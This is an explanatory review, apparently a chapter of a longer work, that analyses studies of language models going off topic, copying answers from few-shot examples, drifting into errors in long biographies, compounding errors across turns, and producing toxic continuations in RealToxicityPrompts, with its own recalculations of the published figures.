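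The team also read the full working behind 112 off-topic answers to find where each went wrong. In 31% of them, the model had misread the question or lost a keyword when it split the question up. Another 62% went wrong during the sub-questions, and only 7% when the model combined its conclusions. The most common single cause, at 41%, was that the search did not return the passage the model needed or the database did not contain it.

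The model gave more off-topic answers when it broke a question into more sub-questions. HotpotQA questions should need two. When the model used more than two, 44% of its answers were off-topic, compared with 22% when it used only one. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra steps fill the context with irrelevant text until the model loses track of the original question. Another possible explanation is that harder questions cause both the extra steps and the off-topic answers. Gao and colleagues' clearest example is a question that asks which of two films has the director who was born first. The model has to find both directors and their birth dates, and it tends to answer with a director's name instead of a film.

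Some newer models seem to handle poor search results better than others. In *NeoQA* (2025), which tests models on invented news events, Phi3 medium tended to choose superficially relevant distractors when the prompt also contained 80 irrelevant documents, while Qwen2.5 14B, a model of similar size, was more stable. The 41% figure for failed searches may therefore be quite specific to text-davinci-002 and its search system.

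### What the correction achieved

The Dr3 procedure adds a checker and a corrector. The checker is the same language model, prompted instead to work out what kinds of answer are possible and then judge whether the given answer fits one of them. On HotpotQA, it agreed with the human labels 92.8% of the time. The published percentages imply that it caught 98 of 115 off-topic answers and wrongly flagged 19 others.

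When the checker flags an answer, the corrector works backwards through the reasoning. It first prompts the model to combine its conclusions again, with a hint that the old answer is wrong. If the new answer also fails the check, the corrector replaces the retrieved passages, trying up to three for each sub-question. As a last resort, it prompts the model to split the question differently.

| Corrections in use | Exact matches | Off-topic, by the checker | Off-topic, by experts |
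|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 23.7% | 23.1% |
| Combine again | 32.0% | 18.1% | not reported |
| Combine again, replace passages | 33.4% | 9.8% | not reported |
| All three | 33.8% | 7.4% | 10.2% |

The experts' column is more reliable than the checker's. The checker and the experts roughly agreed before any correction, but afterwards the checker found fewer off-topic answers than the experts did. This gap is expected when a procedure retries until the checker accepts an answer, because the checker will wrongly accept some off-topic ones.

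By the experts' count, the procedure removed more than half of the off-topic answers, about 64 of 115. But exact matches rose by only about 14, or about 17 under the lenient test, so most of the repaired answers must have become on-topic but wrong. It isn't clear that these repairs help users, because a wrong language looks like a proper answer, while "Edinburgh" is easy to recognize as a mistake when the question asks for a language. The gain in exact matches was similar on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 35.6% to 38.8%.

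### Copying an answer from the examples

Gao and colleagues traced the failures to searching and reasoning, and did not test whether the worked examples contributed. Examples can do so in principle. Here is an invented prompt with three of them:

> Question: Which river flows through Vienna?
> Answer: Danube
>
> Question: Who painted Guernica?
> Answer: Pablo Picasso
>
> Question: In which year did the Titanic sink?
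> Answer: 1912
>
> Question: Which language do most people in Brazil speak?
> Answer:

The prompt makes "Portuguese" probable, but it also raises the probability of "Danube", "Pablo Picasso" and "1912", because each has already followed the word "Answer". If the model repeats one of them, its answer is off-topic.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measured how often GPT-3 copies answers from the examples in its prompt. One test used LAMA, a set of facts written as unfinished sentences, such as "Obama was born in". The prompt contained four completed sentences, and the version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters had to finish a fifth. It repeated one of the four answers in 50.2% of cases, but a repeat was correct in only 24.7%, so at least a quarter of its answers were wrong copies. Its accuracy with four examples was 35.8%. If that figure comes from a comparable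 run, wrong copies make up at least about 40% of its errors.

The model copied the later examples more than the earlier ones:

| Example | Model gives its answer | Its answer is correct | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.7% | 12.2% | 8.5 |
| Second | 19.8% | 11.5% | 8.3 |
| Third | 29.9% | 15.6% | 14.3 |
| Fourth | 26.8% | 10.7% | 16.1 |

The rates for the four positions add up to more than 50.2%, presumably because two examples can share an answer.

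Zhao and colleagues call the preference for frequent answers majority label bias and the preference for late ones recency bias. Both also appeared when the model labelled film reviews as positive or negative. After three positive examples and then one negative, it called nearly 90% of reviews negative, so the last example outweighed the other three. With one set of four examples, changing only their order moved accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. The model also had a third bias, unrelated to the examples, toward words that are common in its training text. It often answered "America" when the right answer was an obscure place.

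Most of these copies were not off-topic in Gao and colleagues' sense, because the LAMA prompts kept to one kind of fact at a time. A model that copied an answer about someone's birthplace still gave a place. Copying leads to an off-topic answer when the examples have answers of different kinds, as in the invented prompt above. The 50.2% figure measures the tendency to copy in a small GPT-3 model, but it is weak evidence of how often a mixed prompt would produce an answer of the wrong kind.

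Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the bias and divides it out. They give the model the same examples followed by an input with no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would rate "N/A" 50% positive and 50% negative, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave 61.8% positive. The correction divides each answer's probability for a real input by its probability for the empty one:

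score(y) = P(y | examples, input) / P(y | examples, "N/A")

and picks the answer with the highest score. Suppose that the model rates a new review 55% positive. The scores are 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 for positive and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18 for negative, so the corrected answer is negative.

This worked well for labelling. With four examples, it raised the small model's average accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. It had much less effect on the open answers in LAMA, where the small model's accuracy rose from 35.8% to 37.4% and the largest GPT-3's fell from 62.0% to 61.8%. One possible reason is that a general preference for some answers is easier to estimate from an empty question than an example's influence on the answer to a particular question.

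Later studies found copying in other models. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (2024) reports high rates, particularly in smaller models. In its illustration, a model asked to count the vowels in "Florida" repeats a 1 or a 2 from the examples instead of answering 3. Not all reuse of an example is a fault. *Contrast Matters* (2026) distinguishes models that take the answer from the example most similar to the new question from models that copy regardless of the question. It still found blind copying under normal conditions of use in models fine-tuned to work with examples, and the amount varied with how the training examples were chosen.

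### The form of the examples and their content

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, asked which parts of an example a model uses. They gave each model 16 examples, first with correct labels and then with labels drawn at random, so that a positive review might be labeled "negative". The experiments covered 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions and six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They tested the largest model, the base version of GPT-3, on six of the datasets.

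Random labels in the examples lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with random labels still did clearly better than prompts without examples, so most of the benefit of examples did not depend on pairing questions with correct answers.

To find out which features of the examples mattered, the team changed one at a time. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences from another source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups they compared. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the input. When the examples were no longer pairs, because either the inputs or the labels had been removed, the model did about as badly as with no examples, or worse. Models thus use the kind of input and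 the kind of answer shown in the examples, but make much less use of which answer goes with which input. This is unsurprising on the Bayesian account of prompts, because a prompt with wrong answers still looks like a set of questions and answers.

Gao and colleagues' results contain a similar pattern, which they do not discuss. On HotpotQA, adding a few plain question-and-answer examples raised exact matches from 8.8% to 21.2%, but the share of answers that contained the reference answer hardly changed, from 27.8% to 28.0%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact matches rose from 4.6% to 20.4%, while the share containing the reference answer fell from 29.8% to 22.8%. The examples seem to have taught the model to give short answers without giving it more knowledge. Long answers are also more likely to contain the right phrase by chance, which could explain some of the fall.

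If a model copies the type of answer used in the examples, a prompt whose answers are all people's names should make it more likely to answer with a name, even when the new question asks for a language. Min and colleagues' results suggest this, but they did not test it. They restricted the model to a set of permitted answers and left free-text answers to later work.

Other results limit the finding about random labels. Losses varied widely around the average, and GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on one financial dataset. Min and colleagues also cite a later study by Kim and colleagues, who reversed the labels instead of randomizing them and found that classification became substantially worse. The two results are compatible because reversed labels are consistent evidence for the opposite rule, while random labels, when there are two to choose from, are correct about half the time and give no evidence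 for any rule.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, whom Min and colleagues also cite, studied prompts whose examples show their reasoning, as those in Dr3 do. They found that wrong equations in the reasoning did comparatively little harm, but reasoning taken from a different question made performance significantly worse. Errors in an example apparently matter less as long as its parts are about the same thing.

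Zhao and colleagues showed that the mix and order of the answers in a prompt matter a great deal, and Min and colleagues showed that their correctness often matters little. These findings are compatible, because in both cases the model treats the answers partly as a set to choose from. Min and colleagues also found that random labels did less harm when each label appeared as often as in the real data. In a few-shot prompt, varying the answers and ordering them sensibly probably matters more than avoiding one mistaken label. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) cites work that ranks the choice of examples as the most important factor.

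### Run-on text and stop sequences

A base model that answers the question about Brazil correctly will usually go on to write more questions, just as it would make up another headline after a list of headlines. A likely continuation is:

> Portuguese
>
> Question: What is the capital of Australia?
> Answer: Canberra
>
> Question: Who wrote Don Quixote?
> Answer: Miguel de Cervantes

Suppose the model starts another question with probability 0.95 after each answer. Without a length limit, it would write 19 further questions on average. With a limit of 200 tokens and about 20 tokens per question and answer, it would have room for roughly ten. A reader who marked everything unrelated to Brazil would mark about 99% of the text, although the answer is correct. The output would fail an exact-match test on the whole text but pass the lenient test.

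More examples make such run-on text more likely. Instruction-tuned models usually produce less of it, since their training includes responses that end.

The usual remedy is a stop sequence, a string of characters that makes the software end generation when it appears in the model's output. The software normally removes the string from the output. The model's probabilities stay the same. For the prompt above, a line break would work because every answer fits on one line. Zhao and colleagues used this rule for their open-ended tasks.

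A line break used as the stop sequence cuts off any answer that needs a second line, and the output is empty if the model begins with a line break. Using "Question:" instead allows longer answers, but it fails if the model changes the format, for example by writing "Q5" or a heading for the next round of the quiz. It also cuts off any answer that contains that string.

ReAct-style prompts need more careful stopping. Their examples contain a search, then the document it returned, then a conclusion. The software has to stop the model after it writes a search and insert the real document. Otherwise the model would probably make one up, because a document follows the search in every example.

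Stop sequences also don't remove an off-topic answer that comes before the stop. They would leave in "Edinburgh", as well as a remark about Brazilian beaches on the same line as "Portuguese".

Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, avoided run-on text by reading the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer instead of generating the whole answer. This method can mark a wrong answer as correct if it starts with the same token as the right one. To check, they reran one task, in which the model fills in a missing word in a story, and let the model write until it reached a space. Accuracy fell by only 0.03 on average.

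A bigger drawback for measuring off-topic answers is that the method ignores every token that does not begin a permitted answer and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In one of Sorensen and colleagues' illustrations, a quiz question asks what an animal in a predicament might choose besides flight, and the rescaled probability of the right answer, "fight for life", is 0.60. The raw probabilities of "fight" and "Fight" add up to only 0.34, so roughly 40% of the total probability was on tokens outside the list. Some of these were harmless, such as "flee", but others may have led to an off-topic answer, and the accuracy figure does not measure how often. Min and colleagues' tests and Zhao and colleagues' labelling tasks also limited the model to permitted answers, so it could not go off topic even when it was wrong.

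## Drift as the text gets longer: Llama 2 and later tests

A model has little room to go off topic in a one-line answer, and a stop sequence cuts off whatever comes after it. A biography of several hundred tokens leaves much more room. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) found that models writing such texts tend to state correct facts first and incorrect ones later, a pattern they call semantic drift. This is related to off-topic drift but differs from it, because a wrong birth date in a biography is still about the person.

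### From correct to incorrect facts

The main test used the base model Llama 2 70B, which wrote Wikipedia-style biographies of 500 people. Each prompt consisted of a sentence introducing a Wikipedia article about the person, followed by the person's name, with no worked examples. The team sampled up to 500 tokens per biography at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. The chat version of the same model then split each biography into single statements, about 44 on average, and found support in Wikipedia for 45% of them.

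The semantic drift score measures how cleanly the correct facts come before the incorrect ones. For a split after the first k of N facts,

SD(k) = ½ × (share of the first k facts that are correct + share of the other N − k facts that are incorrect)

A text's score is the highest SD(k) over all permitted splits, and the drift point is the split with that value. Each side of a permitted split must have at least m facts, where m is a setting.

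Suppose that a biography has ten facts, and that the checker marks them correct, correct, correct, incorrect, correct, incorrect, incorrect, correct, incorrect, incorrect. Some of the possible splits are:

| Split after fact | Correct before the split | Incorrect after it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 9 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 7 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 0.62 |
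| 9 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 1 | 0.78 |

No other split scores higher than 0.86, so the text's score is 0.86 and its drift point comes after the third fact. A text whose correct facts all came before its incorrect ones would score 1.

Llama 2 70B's biographies scored 0.78 on average. Excluding the 41 biographies whose facts were all correct or all incorrect, the average was 0.80. The drift point fell in the first tenth of the facts in 37% of biographies, and only 34 of the 500 had ten or more correct facts before the first error. Other models scored between 0.76 and 0.80, although the share of correct facts ranged from 25% for Falcon 7B to 54% for GPT-4.

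These averages are less striking than they look, because choosing the best of many splits raises the score. Spataru and colleagues expect a score of about 0.5 when there is no clear separation, but ten facts that alternate between correct and incorrect, starting with a correct one, would score 0.78 if a split may leave a single fact on one side, and 0.62 if it must leave at least three.

A shuffling test gives better evidence. The team took the biographies that scored at least 0.75, about 40% of the sample, put each one's correct and incorrect labels in random order 1,000 times, and counted how often the shuffled version scored as high as the original. The main text gives the average probability of this as below 0.02, and the appendix gives it as below 0.02%. Even 0.02 is convincing, because if the order of facts were random, the average for any 40% of the biographies should be at least about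 0.2. So a large minority of the biographies did turn from correct to incorrect, though the evidence for the rest is weaker.

The score picks up some changes of subject because the checker marks true but irrelevant statements as incorrect, such as "Eminem is a singer" in a biography of the rapper Iggy Azalea. But when Spataru and colleagues read biographies with high scores, they found that the text mostly stayed on the person. Some biographies repeated nearly identical facts, some invented a career after one correct sentence, and some added plausible details that were indirectly relevant but false. The score therefore does not measure the rate of off-topic drift.

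One failure in the study was plainly off topic, and it came from the prompt. The team had added an example of a call to a separate question-answering program so that the model could look things up. After finishing a biography, the model sometimes started a new paragraph about how to make such calls, much as models given a few-shot quiz keep writing more questions.

### What stopping early gained and cost

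If most errors come late, a shorter text should be more accurate. Spataru and colleagues first worked out the best case by cutting each biography at its drift point, which requires knowing which facts are correct. They then tried methods that do not need this information. The simplest ends the text as soon as the end marker is among the five most probable tokens.

Another method samples three more biographies of the same person and checks how closely each sentence matches something in them, because invented details are likely to differ between samples. The method ends the text when the mismatch has risen by more than 50% since the first sentence. The same comparison can also be used without ending the text early, by generating five versions of each sentence and keeping the most consistent one.

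| Method | Facts per biography | Share correct | Correct facts per biography | Computation, relative to no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 43.9 | 45% | 19.6 | 1 |
| Stop at the drift point | 10.0 | 82% | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| Stop when the end marker is in the top five | 14.5 | 58% | 8.4 | 0.5 |
| Stop when consistency falls | 13.4 | 68% | 9.1 | 8 |
| Keep the best of five sentences | 40.2 | 53% | 21.4 | 40 |
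| Best of five, and stop when consistency falls | 17.1 | 67% | 11.5 | 19 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. Every method that stopped early lost a large share of the correct facts along with the incorrect ones. Resampling alone kept the number of correct facts up and reduced the incorrect ones from about 24 to 19 per biography, but it took roughly forty times the computation. Letting the model call the question-answering program once per biography made no real difference, and 44% of facts were correct.

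Stopping early also helped less consistently outside biographies. On 5,000 other Wikipedia subjects, the end-marker rule raised one measure of accuracy from 30.9 to 36.6 but lowered another from 19.5 to 12.7, while resampling improved both.

### Whether one odd sentence leads to another

The order of the errors is not enough to identify their cause. One possible cause is feedback from the model's own earlier text, where one odd sentence makes another more likely. Offensive replies could make further offensive replies more likely in the same way.

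Fofadiya (2025), in *Idea-Gated Transformers*, gives an example with a real change of topic. The prompt was about a bat that flew out of a cave and hit something. A fine-tuned version of the Mistral 7B base model completed the sentence with "ground", then explained that Batman is a fictional superhero. Fofadiya chose prompts meant to trap the model and shows only two cases, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't give a rate.

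According to the stronger exposure-bias argument, errors accumulate and text gets steadily worse as it gets longer. A model is trained to predict each token from text that people wrote, but during generation it predicts from its own text, which contains kinds of mistakes that were rare in training. This unfamiliar context should make its predictions worse, leading to more mistakes and an even less familiar context.

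Feedback does not require exposure bias, however. A model that reproduced human writing perfectly would also continue with Batman after a sentence about Batman, because human writers do. What matters for long texts is how easily the model gets back to its subject. Let a be the probability that an on-topic sentence is followed by an off-topic one, and b the probability that an off-topic sentence is followed by another. If both stay constant, the share of off-topic sentences settles at

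a / (a + 1 − b)

If a is 2%, the share is 2% when b is also 2%, about 4% when b is 50%, and 17% when b is 90%. Feedback raises the share in the last two cases, but the share levels off. It keeps growing only if b is 100%, meaning the model never returns. In that case, it reaches about 45% at the thirtieth sentence and eventually nearly 100%.

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested for such growth in a small model trained on Wikipedia articles. The researchers gave the model the opening of an article, followed by either more of the real text or text the model had generated, and compared the next 20 tokens. If errors accumulate, the model should do worse after its own text than after real text, by a margin that grows with the length of that text. People rated how closely each continuation related to what came before, from 0 to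 5. After 20 tokens, the average was 3.43 for real text and 3.31 for the model's own. After 60 tokens, it was 3.93 and 3.80. The gap stayed at about 3%, while the gap in general quality was about 1%, with no clear growth.

The model could also recover from much worse text. Shuffling the words of the real passage made the continuation worse, but the effect faded as the model wrote more. These tests used old, small models and short passages, and the evidence from that period is mixed. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) concluded that exposure bias does cause errors to accumulate and that this leads to poor text. They also argued that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, does not capture this accumulation.

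### Evidence from newer models

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model, in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. Its biographies also became slightly less accurate with length, falling from 94.5% of facts correct at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. The researchers then changed a fact in the first sentence, such as a date of birth, and had the model continue from the false version.

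| Opening sentence | Correct in the first sentence | Correct in the second | Correct in everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As generated | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| With a fact changed | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The false opening barely reduced the accuracy of the rest. In unaltered biographies, an error in one fact was weakly correlated (about 0.1) with an error in the next, and not measurably with errors in later facts. Length also had little effect. A section on someone's career was about as accurate after 400 words on their early life as after 100.

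The best explanation was that the model ran out of reliable facts. When it wrote 400 words on one part of a person's life, accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points lower than when it split them between two parts. The same explanation would also fit Llama 2's biographies, which start with easy facts such as a person's occupation. It also suggests how real drift could happen, since a model that has run out of facts about its subject can repeat itself, invent something or change the subject. GPT-4o does not seem to have changed the subject often. Zhao, Liu and colleagues left out a step that filters irrelevant statements, partly because they had seen no completely irrelevant ones in the responses.

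Some errors do lead a model to make more errors. For *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues wrote questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly, then justified the answer with a false claim. In a separate check, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%, so missing knowledge cannot explain most of these false claims. Justifying a wrong answer requires a false claim, but a model can continue a biography accurately after a wrong birth date. An off-topic sentence is probably more like the wrong answer, because it changes what the next sentence would naturally be about. The GPT-4o test would measure drift better if it used an off-topic sentence instead of a changed date.

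*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports stronger accumulation, particularly in larger models. In tests of the Qwen3 family, an unsupported claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. On one question set, the rate of unsupported claims rose over a response by 14% of its initial value in the smallest model and by 153% in the largest, 32-billion-parameter model.

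The title overstates the problem for large models. The share of unsupported claims rose from 63% to about 72% in the smallest model and from 11% to about 28% in the largest, so the largest model deteriorated more but was still far more accurate at the end. Neighbouring errors can also share a cause, such as when a response reaches an obscure part of its subject. Chakrabarti partly addresses this by experimentally adjusting the model's token probabilities at risky points after a first error, which reduced later unsupported claims by 35% to 74% across six models. However, the adjustment relied on a stronger model's probabilities, and the work is a single-author preprint, so the result needs independent confirmation.

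### Errors across turns

In a conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of the prompt, so its output can also affect what it writes in later turns. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this with simple arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added it to a running total. A few worked examples in the prompt showed the format.

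Long tasks fail more often even without feedback. If each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, the probability that t steps all succeed is p^t. It falls to one half after

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Evidence of feedback has to show that p itself falls when earlier answers are wrong. Qwen3 32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but fewer than half its runs were still free of errors within 15 turns. That corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, so p had apparently fallen.

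To find out why, the team replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, even in larger models. Models that write out their reasoning before each answer were unaffected. A history full of errors resembles a few-shot prompt with wrong answers. Min and colleagues found that such prompts did little harm in classification, so the effect probably depends on the task.

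Later work also supports the idea of feedback across turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that a counter which the model wrote out and raised by one at each step stayed accurate where the running total had failed. It also cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover. The arithmetic tests give no rate for changes of subject, though, because they count mistakes in the task, and a wrong total is still an attempt at the sum.

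### Word overlap and repeated runs

A cheaper way to look for drift is to compare the words at the start and end of a text. Naparstek (2026), in *Projected Autoregression*, collects the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the first third, A, and in the last third, B, and computes

drift = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The fraction is the Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words the two parts share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. Naparstek used it to compare ordinary generation with a new method, which predicts a point in the space of token representations and then picks the nearest token. In each setting, the model continued 50 prompts for up to 150 tokens.

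| Setting | Word-overlap drift |
|---|---|
| Ordinary generation, greedy | 0.454 |
| Ordinary generation, greedy with a repetition penalty | 0.966 |
| Ordinary generation, top-p of 0.95 | 0.906 |
| New method, four versions | 0.884 to 0.952 |

Naparstek describes drift as high, above 0.88, for every method except greedy selection. Greedy selection scores low only because it repeats itself, and a text that repeated one sentence throughout would have a perfect score of 0. The repetition penalty raises the measured drift whether or not the subject changes.

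A high score is also normal for text that stays on its subject. Suppose an article about a library begins with the words library, council, hours, Sunday, open and reader, and ends with library, children, books, evening, staff and borrow. The two parts share one word out of eleven, which gives a drift of 0.91. Even if each part had 20 different content words and they shared four, the drift would be 0.89. Naparstek's comparison includes no human-written text, so we cannot tell how much of the 0.9 is ordinary variation in wording.

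Naparstek read ten texts from each version of the new method by hand, checking for shifts of voice, such as an explanation that turns into an advertisement. Five of the ten texts shifted in one version, and none did after the token representations were also trained. Reading by hand showed the difference more clearly than the overlap score, which changed only from 0.952 to 0.916, but the sample was very small.

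Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, uses "drift" differently, to mean the variation between answers when the same prompt is run 20 or 30 times. The main measure is the number of different answers divided by the number of runs.

| Model and temperature | Different answers per run | Average word overlap between answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 0 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
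| Llama 3.1 8B, 0 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini, 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.47 |

Identical answers would still score 0.03 to 0.05 on the first measure, because one answer always counts as different. Even allowing for this, both models' answers varied at temperature 0, despite greedy selection. Nicholson attributes part of such variation to the software and hardware that run the model.

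This variation is different from off-topic drift. One of Nicholson's prompts is a request for advice on starting a vegetable garden, and 30 runs could give 30 different answers that are all about vegetable gardens. A model could also turn from the bat to Batman in every run, which would show no variation. Differences between runs are more useful as a sign of possible invented details. Spataru and colleagues used them this way, but they had to compare the answers sentence by sentence.

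## Offensive continuations of ordinary sentences: RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues used a classifier to detect toxicity, instead of the human readers that studies of drift need, so they could test language models on about 100,000 prompts, with some 2.5 million continuations per model. In 25 attempts per prompt, GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation for half of the non-toxic prompts. The share of all continuations that were toxic is much lower, and both figures depend on how the team chose the prompts.

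### Half-sentences from the web

The prompts came from the OpenWebText Corpus, a public imitation of the private collection on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. The corpus contains about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues scored its sentences for toxicity with Perspective, drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first halves became the prompts, which averaged about 12 tokens. Cleaning left 77,272 non-toxic prompts, which scored below 0.5, and 21,744 toxic ones.

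For each prompt, each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. All the models were base models, and the prompts contained no worked examples. One model, CTRL, begins every text with a code for the kind of source it should imitate. The team tested it once with the code for web links and once with the code for Wikipedia.

The table shows each model's toxicity probability over 25 continuations. The percentage in brackets is the per-continuation rate that would produce that probability if every prompt carried the same risk.

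| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.90 (8.8%) | 0.60 (3.6%) | |
| GPT-2 | 0.88 (8.1%) | 0.48 (2.6%) | 0.33 (1.6%) |
| GPT-3 | 0.87 (7.8%) | 0.50 (2.7%) | |
| CTRL, web code | 0.85 (7.3%) | 0.50 (2.7%) | |
| CTRL, Wikipedia code | 0.82 (6.6%) | 0.44 (2.3%) | |

GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 in the table, yet their rates are nearly the same. Size may matter more when there is no prompt. A version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters matched the smaller version in the table on non-toxic prompts, but its toxicity probability without a prompt was 0.45, compared with 0.33 for the smaller model.

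### From prompts to single continuations

The percentages come from running the at-least-once formula backwards. If q is the toxicity probability, then

p = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/25)

For GPT-3 on non-toxic prompts, q is 0.50 and p is 2.7%. For GPT-2 without a prompt, q is 0.33 and p is 1.6%, or about one continuation in 60. The 1.6% is a fair estimate of the real rate because every continuation without a prompt starts from the same point and so has the same chance of being toxic.

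Prompts differ in risk, however, so 2.7% is the lowest average that could have produced GPT-3's result. A high-risk prompt can add many toxic continuations to the average but counts only once as a failed prompt. If a prompt's risk rises from 20% to 40% per continuation, it produces twice as many toxic continuations on average, but its chance of producing at least one in 25 rises only from 99.6% to nearly 100%.

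In mathematical terms, the curve 1 − (1 − p)^25 is concave: it rises steeply at first and then flattens. By Jensen's inequality, the average height of such a curve over many prompts cannot exceed its height at their average risk:

0.50 = average of [1 − (1 − p)^25] ≤ 1 − (1 − average p)^25

The average p must therefore be at least 2.7%. Three invented sets of prompts, all with the same toxicity probability, show how far above this minimum the average can be:

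| Risk per continuation | Prompts with a toxic continuation in 25 | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% for every prompt | 50% | 2.7% |
| 1% for half of them, 5.8% for the rest | 50% | 3.4% |
| Zero for half of them, 20% for the rest | 50% | 10% |

The conversion also helps compare results based on different numbers of samples. Gehman and colleagues tested PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-2 as it writes. They reported a toxicity probability of 0.17 on non-toxic prompts, compared with 0.48 for plain GPT-2. But PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, so they drew only ten per prompt. The heading of their results table gives 25 for every method. If all prompts were equally risky, a probability of 0.17 in ten attempts would become 0.37 in 25. The true figure for 25 attempts should lie between 0.17 and 0.37, so PPLM probably reduced toxicity less than the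 published comparison suggests.

### Innocuous prompts that failed in every model

For 1,225 prompts, about 1.2% of the total, each of the five set-ups in the table wrote at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. For 327 of these prompts, every version of GPT-2 that the team had modified to be less toxic did too.

Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the beginning of a set phrase. One innocuous prompt was "So, I'm starting to think she's full", which has a common mild ending and a common vulgar one, and the models wrote both. Another broke off while the writer was describing how some men had sworn at them and called them something, so almost any realistic ending would contain an insult.

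Gehman and colleagues do not explain why quotation marks are risky, but a plausible reason is that they are evidence about the rest of the document. An opening quotation mark makes it nearly certain that speech comes next, and people swear more in speech than in the surrounding prose. A newspaper that never insults anyone in its own reporting may still quote someone else's insult. Perspective scores only the words, so it would give the quoted insult a high score too.

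These failures have little to do with drift. The insult about the swearing men is on topic, and a continuation that avoided it would have to change the topic.

### Toxic sentences with harmless openings

RealToxicityPrompts contains equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, because toxic sentences are rare on the web and a random sample would have contained too few to study. Half of the sampled sentences scored 0.5 or more, compared with only 2.1% of whole pages in OpenWebText. An average over all the prompts would therefore not describe any ordinary use of a language model.

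Looking only at the non-toxic prompts does not remove this problem, because the team selected whole sentences, and a sentence can begin harmlessly and end in an insult. According to the published counts, about 50,000 of the sampled sentences were toxic, but only 21,744 of the prompts were. Even if every toxic prompt came from a toxic sentence, at least 27,000 non-toxic prompts, or about 35%, must be the opening halves of toxic sentences.

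Such openings are probably riskier than average, since a model that predicts text well should sometimes predict the ending the human writer chose. Suppose they lead to a toxic continuation 5% of the time and other openings do so 1.5% of the time. A set with 35% risky openings would then have a rate of 2.7%, and a set with only 2% would have a rate of 1.6%. The 5% and 1.5% are invented to illustrate how the choice of sentences alone could account for much of the measured rate.

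Some of these sentences may also have appeared in the models' training text. CTRL's training text included OpenWebText, and the collection used for GPT-2 overlaps with OpenWebText by about 29%. A model could therefore have memorized the toxic second half of a sentence. Memorization is unlikely to be the main cause of the high rates, because GPT-1 trained only on books and had the highest rates.

The appendix to Gehman and colleagues' paper describes CTRL as one model trained on several sources, with a code that indicates which source to imitate. Yet they treated CTRL with its Wikipedia code as a model trained only on Wikipedia, and were surprised that it was almost as toxic as the others. An opening half-sentence from an angry web page is strong evidence that the text is not from Wikipedia, and it may have outweighed the code.

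### When the prompt is already offensive

Toxic prompts led to toxic continuations far more often than non-toxic ones did. *GLaM* examined this relationship in more detail with 10,000 of the same prompts and found that the toxicity of its model's continuations rose closely with the toxicity of the prompts. In the original human sentences, the second half became slightly less toxic as the first half became more toxic.

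Human continuations become less toxic after an insult largely because of the way Gehman and colleagues selected the sentences, as the GLaM team points out. One rude phrase is usually enough to make a sentence toxic. A sentence with a harmless first half could therefore enter the upper half of the scale only if its second half was toxic, while a sentence that opened with an insult needed nothing more. This makes the human halves a poor baseline for how people normally continue hostile text, so comparing models with them doesn't show that people calm down after an insult while models escalate.

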